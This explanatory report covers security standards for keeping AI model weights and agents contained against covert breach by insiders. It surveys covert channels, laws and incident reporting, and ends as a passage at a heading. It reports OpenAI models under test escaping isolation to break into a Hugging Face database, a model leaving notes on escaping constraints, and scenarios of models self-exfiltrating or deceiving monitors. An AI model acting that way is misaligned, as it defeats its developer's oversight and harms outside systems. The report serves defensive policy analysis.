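# Security standards for containing AI systems against covert breach by insiders

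## What a containment environment is and who can breach it

A containment environment is the set of machines, networks, premises and rules that keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) inside a defined boundary. AI companies need such environments while they train a model, while their own researchers work with it, and while someone tests it before release.

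Some boundaries are much stricter than others. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a model serving paying customers has to answer requests over the internet, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. At the other extreme, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Inside it they place weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them.

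A person with a valid badge, an outside helper, or the AI system itself may get something across either kind of boundary without anyone noticing.

### What can cross the boundary

The weights are the most obvious thing to protect. They are stored in one or more files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. RAND concentrated on them because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

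Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of weights, secrets or data out of the environment, and nobody can reverse it for weights. The original file stays where it was, so its owner may not notice the theft. The thief can make any number of copies, so recovering one leaves the rest in circulation. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't cancel a stolen model, which keeps working even after the company trains a new one. The developer also can't monitor the model on machines it doesn't control. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) adds that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the developer's safety training. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked".

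An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on a computer by itself, can act outside its containment environment while its weights stay inside. If it finds a route to the internet, it can do harm on other people's machines. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. This differs from self-exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights to an outside machine. Operators can still switch off an agent that runs on their own hardware, although this does not repair the damage already done. Once a model has copied itself elsewhere, someone else controls whether that copy is switched off.

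Secrets about how a company makes its models are harder to define and locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights and defines them as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some are only a few lines long, and experts at the study's workshop thought that even a very important one could leak through an overheard phone call. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a conference room. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights (Los Angeles Times, *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, 2026).

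Stolen weights may not always be a greater loss than stolen algorithmic insights. Weights give the thief one working model at once, whereas an insight isn't usable on its own, and a thief without computing power and skilled engineers may gain little from it. But a rival who has both can apply the insight to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which suggests how valuable such insights can be.

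### Forced breach, covert breach and the kinds of insider

A forced breach is an open attack, such as an armed raid on a data centre. A covert breach uses stealth, deceit or misuse of legitimate access rather than force, and the person behind it intends or can expect it to go unnoticed. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and only two, armed break-in and military takeover, involve open force by definition. A few others, such as defeating the physical protection on hardware, could be forced or covert. Most of the 38 are quieter methods, such as exploiting software flaws, using stolen credentials, bribery, extortion, planting job candidates and going through suppliers with access to information.

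The difference matters to defenders mainly because it affects how soon they can respond. Staff who see a raid can call the police and shut down machines, but a covert breach may continue until someone looks in the right place. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent and capable groups go undiscovered for years.

Many covert breaches involve an insider. In CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an insider is any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The definition takes in contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff as well as employees, and the words "or had" bring in people who have already left. Insiders cause breaches in quite different states of mind:

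- A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance.
- A coerced insider acts under threat. CISA's typology has no separate heading for this, though RAND lists extortion beside bribery as a way to reach weights.
- A deceived insider believes the action is harmless, as when an employee opens an infected attachment. CISA classes this as accidental.
- A careless insider knows the rules and ignores them, for example by letting a stranger follow through a secure door.

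No single personnel measure covers all four. A background check might turn up debts or a grudge, but it won't identify an honest engineer who is about to lose a storage device. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails won't stop someone who has taken a bribe. A technical limit on what one person can move across the boundary, however, works the same way whatever the motive.

An insider may also have an accomplice, a person or AI system that helps get something across the boundary. CISA calls insiders who work with an outside party "collusive threats". The accomplice need not handle the protected material. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and alleged that a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge to make him appear present, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

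Recent security work extends the word "insider" to AI systems, which is reasonable because a model working inside a company has credentials, reads internal documents and runs code. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that may sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat", although version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to it. Most categories of human insider also apply to models, though the coerced insider has no obvious counterpart. A model may pursue aims its developer did not intend, or a person may trick it into handing over its own weights. It can also do the equivalent of a careless act. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant could show restricted material to a user who has no right to see it.

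### Why outward-facing defences do little

Guards, firewalls and encryption block unauthorized access, but insiders can get past them using access they were given. An insider shows the guard a genuine badge and logs in from an approved machine under their own name, so the connection doesn't break the firewall's rules. Some insiders also hold the key to encrypted files or work every day through software that does.

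RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. A system at SL2 has guarded data centres, visitor logs, encrypted weights, hardware security keys and outside security reviews, but RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, where fewer people have access and software lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. Another measure is two-person control, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive action.

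Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the words "without authorization" to the transfer, whatever access the person holds. A researcher who is authorised to read a training recipe therefore commits a breach by passing it to a competitor. A control that only verifies identity cannot catch this, because the researcher is misusing legitimate access.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in ordinary software half a century ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program, or "service," that someone else wrote. If the service calculates taxes, the customer has to give it his income figures. The problem is how he can be sure that it does not pass them on to its author.

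Access control is not enough to protect a customer from a service, because the customer has given the service access to his data. Lampson observed that the service can still harm him in two ways. It may calculate wrongly, which leaves him with the wrong answer as evidence for a claim, or it may leak his data, generally without any sign.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and its author can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the author is supposed to receive, and Lampson's example is the bill. If the service may charge any of 1,024 different amounts, its choice can carry up to 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the bill looks like any other. Covert channels are paths that carry information although nobody designed or permitted them to. For example, one program can send a message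 by varying how busy it keeps the computer, and another can read it by measuring the computer's speed. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption as another example.

Lampson then looked for rules to stop the leaks. The program must keep no memory from one use to the next. Total isolation, in which it calls no other program, would be enough, but he thought it quite impractical. His weaker rule lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. For bills and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel, for instance by working out the bill from a published price list. The system must then make the program's visible behaviour match the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity.

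According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

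A limit on channel capacity can be a strong defence for weights but almost none for a short secret, because the time a leak takes is the size of the material divided by the rate of the channel. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a note of 2,000 characters (16,000 bits) would take less than four and a half hours. Compression would shorten both times, but not enough to change this conclusion. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this protection for weights when they call for a physical cap on the bandwidth out of each weight enclave.

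Two of Lampson's conditions look harder to meet for AI agents than for a tax program. Agents often need memory to do long tasks, and Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The defender must also find every channel in order to block it, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this in even a moderately complex system.

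### Developer, builder and operator

Lampson's scheme depends on a supervisor that nobody can confine. The supervisor is the part of the operating system that runs all the other programs, and the customer has to trust it not to leak his data or help a confined program do so. In a containment environment, much of that trust falls on the builder, meaning whoever designs, constructs or configures the environment. A builder who leaves a remote-support connection in place, or sets up error reports that go to an outside office, has created a path across the boundary. If a model or an employee then uses that path, the builder has been an accomplice, perhaps unknowingly. The connection may appear in the plans as routine maintenance. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned draft, even lists distrust of construction firms among its optional assumptions.

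Besides the builder, there is a developer, the company that trains the model, and an operator, whoever runs AI systems inside the environment from day to day. Suppose that Alder, the developer, trains a model and wants an independent test of it. Birch, the builder, designs and installs an isolated computer cluster for the purpose, and Cedar, the operator, runs the tests there each day. Cedar is also an evaluation vendor, an outside firm that supplies or runs environments in which models are tested. Birch's engineers remain insiders under CISA's definition after they hand over the cluster, because they know how it works.

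Now suppose Alder is the developer, builder and operator. Its infrastructure team sets up the cluster, and its researchers run the tests. Fewer outsiders learn the layout, but no other firm has its own reason to check the work.

Duties to prevent a breach can come from four sources. A statute binds whoever it names. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A published standard, such as the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, describes what good protection requires, but it binds nobody until a law or an agreement adopts it. A contract binds its parties and can require a supplier to impose the same security requirements on its subcontractors. In broad terms, negligence law requires people to take reasonable care against harm they can foresee, and it can protect someone who has no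 contract with them.

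## What statutes and regulatory codes require

AI security laws apply mainly to developers, and only to those that train very large models. A developer's duties depend on how much computing power went into its model, how much revenue it earns, and where it offers or runs the model. The main rules come from the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois. The state laws share much of their wording, so one set of documents may satisfy many of the requirements in all three, but their deadlines, audits and penalties differ.

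### Which developers the rules bind

The EU's AI Act places its security duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and count later fine-tuning towards the total. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company above that threshold is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers. New York originally defined these companies by computing power, but its legislature switched to California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

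These definitions leave out most other firms that work on a containment environment. In the earlier example, only Alder, which trains the model, is a frontier developer. Birch, which builds the environment, and Cedar, which operates it, have no duties under the state laws, even if a breach happens through Birch's wiring or Cedar's staff. Alder also doesn't "deploy" the model by giving it to Cedar for evaluation, so it doesn't yet have to publish the transparency report required with a release.

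The state laws also apply to companies without offices in those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major developer. It is less clear whether the laws cover a model that a company uses only internally, in some other state. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's law as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which might exclude such a model. SB 53's definitions contain no territorial limit.

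The rules also start at different times: as of October 2026, those in California and the EU are in force, but those in New York and Illinois are not. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. In the EU, the duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which enforces them, gained its powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

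### What the rules say about weights and insiders

All three states require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties plainly include employees. They may not include a model, since a party is normally a person or a company, but a separate item covers the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, is worded slightly more strictly than California's SB 53. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how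 it "approaches" them.

None of the three laws defines "unreleased", and the word could be read in two ways when a company sells access to a model over the internet but keeps the weights to itself. Since the statutes use "unreleased" to describe the weights, the better reading is that they remain unreleased until the developer publishes them. If selling access counted as release, the duty would end just when a model becomes commercially valuable.

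The clause also covers only weights, so it doesn't require a developer to protect its algorithmic insights. If those are stolen, the developer may have a trade-secrets claim.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. It doesn't mention insiders or define "adequate". The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Providers may also demonstrate compliance in other ways.

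A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its protections are meant to withstand. The choice matters because, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out, the appropriate protections depend on the goal. Insiders must be among the attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four measures in the Code against them:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or change unreleased weights or the systems that manage them
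- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes, or isolated testing environments, around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration
- checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The Code therefore treats a model as a possible insider, much more explicitly than the state laws do. It also calls for regular inspections of restricted sites for unauthorised people or devices, which might uncover a recorder hidden in a meeting room. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies writing a framework along the Code's lines. The template adds encryption of model weights and limits on unmonitored internal access to them.

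According to the METR template, these security measures do not apply to a model that is inferior to at least one open-weight model on the market, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model worse than one that is free. That reasoning holds for stolen weights, but it is weaker for an agent that gets out of its test environment, because the availability of a better model does not protect the server the agent breaks into.

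### Models that never leave the company

An insider's best opportunity may come before a model's release, while researchers are already working with it. The state laws cover this period by requiring a large frontier developer's framework to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months. In California, it can choose another reasonable schedule by announcing it in writing, while in New York and Illinois state agencies have some input on the schedule.

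These summaries go to the government in confidence. All three states exempt them from public-records requests, and the agencies must limit which officials can see them. These precautions are sensible because a description of how a model might evade its developer's oversight would also be useful to someone who wanted to help the model do so.

EU law is less clear on internal models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a developer could argue that Article 55 does not cover an unreleased model. But the Code's measures are largely about protecting unreleased weights, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. A company that has signed the Code therefore has a weak basis for ignoring it during development, while a non-signatory has more room to argue that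 Article 55 does not yet apply.

### Fines and audits

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

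New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating there without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois law bars private lawsuits based on the law itself, but this does not settle whether someone harmed by a breach can claim compensation under other law.

A $1 million state fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can count as large, which has just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The state fines are too small to make better security worth the cost to a reluctant company, though a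 public lawsuit might still hurt its reputation.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audits as the most significant difference between the three laws. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although the law firm says Illinois goes beyond California on this point.

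The Illinois legislature seems to have recognized that an auditor is a new insider. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict taking notes or removing documents.

### Defence contracts and voluntary promises

The US federal government has so far relied on procurement and persuasion. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, with insider threats among the risks to address. The framework binds a company only through its contracts with the department, but it can still matter a great deal to a developer that wants defence work. A defence contract could also, in principle, override part of California's SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract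 between a frontier developer and a federal body.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory faces no penalty merely for ignoring it. But SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A signatory that claimed to have controls it had never installed might therefore violate SB 53, even though the accord itself is voluntary.

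### When a developer must report a breach

The three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define almost word for word in the same way. It means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
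- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

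| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
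| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
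| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | As above |
| | Death | 10 days | As above |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |

The EU deadlines are for a first report, which the developer can complete later. In every jurisdiction, the time limit starts only when the developer knows or has reason to believe that something has happened, so a covert breach that nobody discovers never has to be reported.

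### Three breaches under the reporting rules

Suppose an employee of a large frontier developer copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a private drive, and the company finds out a week later. Nobody has been hurt. The three state laws don't require the company to report the theft. The clause on weights requires a death or an injury, and the clause on deception doesn't apply because the employee, not the model, deceived the company. No catastrophic risk has materialised either, and a fall in the company's share price would not count as property damage, because all three laws exclude loss of equity value.

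The grammar suggests that the words about death and injury qualify unauthorised access and modification as well as exfiltration, since all three share a single object, the weights, and the qualification comes after it. On this reading, unauthorised access is not reportable by itself. Even if it were, the duty would still miss many insiders, because they had permission to access what they copied.

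The 24-hour rule does not fill the gap. It applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger, and a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it has caused an injury or meets another part of the definition. If neither were true, the law, read literally, would not require a developer to report within 24 hours that a terrorist group had just obtained its weights, though any sensible company would call the authorities.

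The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 use a broader definition, which also covers a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps decide which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, and the company's duty to report uses the narrower one. It is also debatable whether copying a file causes a loss of property, since the owner still has the original. Even if the company had no duty to report the theft, an employee whose job includes managing these risks could tell the Attorney General about it if they had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

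Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, described an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act in which a "safety incident" included unauthorised access to weights if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. New York adopted California's injury requirement when it brought its law closer to California's.

The EU Code lists exfiltration of weights as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would most likely have five days to report the employee's theft. A Californian company could therefore have to report a theft in San Francisco to EU regulators but not to California. A provider that has not signed the Code must rely on Article 55 of the AI Act alone. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, so the company could argue that a quiet theft does not qualify.

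An AI agent might escape its isolated environment during a test and enter a stranger's server, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. If no weights have moved and nobody is hurt, the state reporting duty depends on the clause about deception. The developer must report the episode if the agent disguised its activity to get past the developer's monitoring and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is no duty to report if the agent simply found an open connection and used it, because that involves no deception. The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill does not necessarily test whether a model will deceive its own developer. Under the Code, this kind of intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, again with a five-day deadline, though a company might dispute the word "serious" if the agent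 did little damage.

In the last case, a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the company. The state definition does not specify who must carry out the exfiltration, so it can be a model, but that clause still does not apply without an injury. The clause on deception probably does apply if the model misled its monitors to make the copy, because evading the developer's control is one of the listed forms of conduct behind a catastrophic risk. If the model needed no deceit because nobody was watching that route, the developer may again have nothing to report. Oddly, the company with the weaker monitoring then has the lighter duty. The Code avoids this problem by naming self-exfiltration directly.

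A high reporting threshold may keep regulators from missing serious incidents among reports of misdirected files and overly broad permissions. But confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights should be rare, and the harm may come long after the theft. If a report arrives only after the first injury, the authorities can do little about the stolen copy. New York's earlier test, whether the event suggests that critical harm could follow, would have excluded trivial cases without requiring that someone be hurt first.

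A developer can close the gap for itself by committing in its framework to report to the state any confirmed theft of weights. SB 53 then requires it to keep that commitment, and it may be fined if it doesn't.

### Documented practices without a required strength

The state laws all let the developer decide what its framework promises, then require it to keep those promises. None requires the weights to withstand any particular attacker. A developer could comply with the clause on weights by writing that it protects unreleased weights with passwords and an annual training course, and then doing so. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

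A developer may redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity. The passages about security are the most likely to need redaction, so readers outside the company might not be able to tell how strong the protection is. The developer must describe the character of the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Illinois's audits improve on this, but only partly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended. An auditor may discover, for example, that a two-person rule exists only on paper. But the developer decides how its processes are intended to operate. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which may expose a weak framework, but the act sets no security level that the framework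 must meet.

Legislators in New York and California considered stronger requirements than they enacted. A version of New York's RAISE Act on the State Senate's website would have required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act's transparency requirements contain no such duty. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. New York also dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

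The European Code's drafters also appear to have considered a fixed minimum before they settled on a goal that each company sets for itself. An older version of METR's template, which METR (2025) notes followed the third draft of the Code, called for protections "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for riskier models. SL3 is the level at which RAND's scale begins to address insiders. The Code still goes further than the state laws, because signatories must count insiders among their attackers and take specific measures against them.

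### How other industries made security standards binding

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Federal agencies or industry bodies set up each regime because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The regimes used rewards and penalties so that a firm that neglected security stood to lose more than it saved.

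Mitch and colleagues found four elements that such a regime needs. An organisation must have the authority, money and expertise to run it. Security requirements must tell firms how to protect their systems, data and premises. Somebody must verify compliance, for example through audits or reports. Finally, the rules must be enforceable, for example through fines or the withdrawal of a benefit the firm already has. Where one of these elements was missing or weak, fewer firms complied and gaps in security were more common. Mitch and colleagues also stress fitting the requirements to each firm's risk and capacity, and being open with the firms and others affected.

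The state AI laws look lopsided by this measure. They provide for reporting and lawsuits, and Illinois adds verification, but the developer largely sets its own security requirements. The EU has stronger enforcement and somewhat firmer requirements, at least for companies that sign the Code. This comparison is only suggestive, because seven case studies can't establish how much each element contributes, and a chemical plant differs from a company whose most valuable asset can be stored on a set of disks.

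For AI, Mitch and colleagues outline four options and rate them on security, likely compliance and burden:

- Government-enforced standards score high on security and compliance but impose the heaviest burden. Congress would have to pass a law, and a new institute in the Department of Commerce would assign developers to risk tiers, approve their security plans, inspect them and test their defences. It could suspend a developer's operations.
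- Authorisation for federal use scores in the middle on all three. Developers would meet security standards in return for access to government customers, much as the defence legislation envisages.
- An industry-run certification scheme would be easier on companies but probably less strict, since tough requirements might discourage them from joining.
- Self-regulation with government help, such as shared intelligence and help with vetting staff, imposes the least burden and offers the least security.

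Mitch and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, since none of the schemes exists for AI. The state laws attach legal penalties to standards that companies choose for themselves. This combines the enforcement of the first option with much of the freedom of the last, so the laws do not fit neatly into any of the four.

### The case for flexible duties, and the case against

There are good arguments for keeping statutes flexible. Methods of attack and defence change faster than legislatures can amend a statute, so a law that prescribed today's best practice might soon make companies spend money on outdated controls. California's legislature expected even its definitions to need changing, and told the state's Department of Technology to review them every year. There is also no finished standard yet for the highest level of protection. The SL5 proposal is still a draft and has no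 specific measures against models as insiders, so a law that required compliance with it today would not specifically address that threat. Mitch and colleagues add that overly strict rules could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness.

The concern about small firms is weaker here than usual, because the state laws already place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A rule could also set a minimum level of security without prescribing methods, by naming the class of attacker that a developer must withstand and leaving the engineering to the company. Nuclear regulators do this when they define a threat that every plant must be ready for.

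The main objection to flexible duties is that they favor companies that promise less. Under SB 53, a company that commits to two-person control over its weights risks a fine each time it fails, while it is almost impossible to show that a competitor has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Competition makes this worse because security costs money and slows research, so a company that spends less on it may release its next model sooner. The harm from a theft also falls largely on people outside the company. The regulators described by Mitch and colleagues concluded that the market would not provide enough protection in this situation.

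Still, a voluntary code may become a de facto standard over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU Code may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. If enough companies adopt its measures against insiders, a developer without them would find it harder to claim that its security was adequate. But wide adoption would establish only which measures are normal, such as background checks and sandboxes, and not how capable an attacker they must stop.

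The case for a fixed minimum seems stronger for the weights of the most capable models, because a single theft is irreversible and few companies would have to comply. Good practice for the rest of a containment environment is still developing, so legislatures probably can't usefully require more than documentation and testing for now. Even a narrow minimum would require lawmakers to decide which attackers a developer must be able to stop, which they have so far left to developers.

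## Choosing the attacker the environment must withstand

A duty to keep an AI system "secure" has no definite meaning until someone names an attacker. A locked server room may stop a curious visitor but not an intelligence agency that has recruited the caretaker. Suppose Alder's contract requires Birch to build a "secure" cluster, and an employee then steals the model weights. Birch can argue that it kept every outsider out, and Alder can argue that a cluster whose weights were stolen was not secure. If the contract had named an employee with a valid login and a month to prepare, Birch would have known what to build, and the two would have less to argue about.

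The choice of attacker also largely determines how much money and effort the defenses require. Ordinary commercial software already includes many measures against amateurs, while measures against the most capable states may change how a whole company works.

### Older standards that separate stealth from force

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has defined design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, these are general descriptions of the adversaries that a plant's physical protection must defend against "with high assurance". One covers sabotage that releases radiation, and the other covers theft of weapons-usable material.

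The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* includes attack by stealth and "deceptive actions" in both threats, alongside violent assault. The attackers are well trained and willing to die, and they know which equipment to look for. They also have inside help, either active, such as disabling an alarm, or passive, such as providing information. The regulation lists "an internal threat" and "a cyber attack" separately, so a plant can't prepare only for insiders who assist an armed group.

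The distinction between active and passive help also applies well to AI. An employee who tells an outsider which machine holds the weights is a passive accomplice. They may never open the weights file, so its access log would not reveal them.

A regulator can also choose too weak an attacker. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed a threat of three people and one passive insider, which had hardly changed since the 1970s, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The conventional wisdom was that the authorities would detect any conspiracy of more than a few members. The NRC strengthened the threat by order after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) made the main changes a general rule. The rule also removed the words "a knowledgeable individual" from the description of inside help, which leaves room for more than one insider. Congress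 had told the NRC to consider help from several employees at once. Two-person control can fail in that case because both people may be dishonest.

The public rule leaves out the number of attackers and their exact weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps these details in restricted documents, which it can update quickly, without amending the rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's wording. The secrecy avoids helping attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the assumed threat is strong enough. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who carried out the 11 September attacks. The NRC disagreed and cited a statistical analysis, but didn't publish the number it had chosen. It also declined to make plants defend themselves against aircraft, because it thought airport and airline security could do this better.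 A design basis threat therefore divides responsibility for defence between a company and the state. How to divide it is also a question for AI companies facing the strongest attackers.

US specifications for secure containers, such as safes for classified papers, distinguish stealth from force more sharply. They rate surreptitious, covert and forced entry separately, each by how long an intruder would have to work. Broadly, surreptitious entry leaves no trace that even an expert could find, covert entry leaves traces that only an inspection would find, and forced entry leaves obvious damage. A "covert breach" of a containment environment could be either of the first two. A safe can resist a skilled lock-picker for much longer than a drill, and a buyer with guards nearby may accept that because the guards would hear the drill.

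An operator could rate an AI environment the same way, by estimating how long someone with legitimate access would need to move the weights out unnoticed. The earlier estimate that leaking a terabyte at one bit per second would take 250,000 years is such a rating, but only for one channel.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

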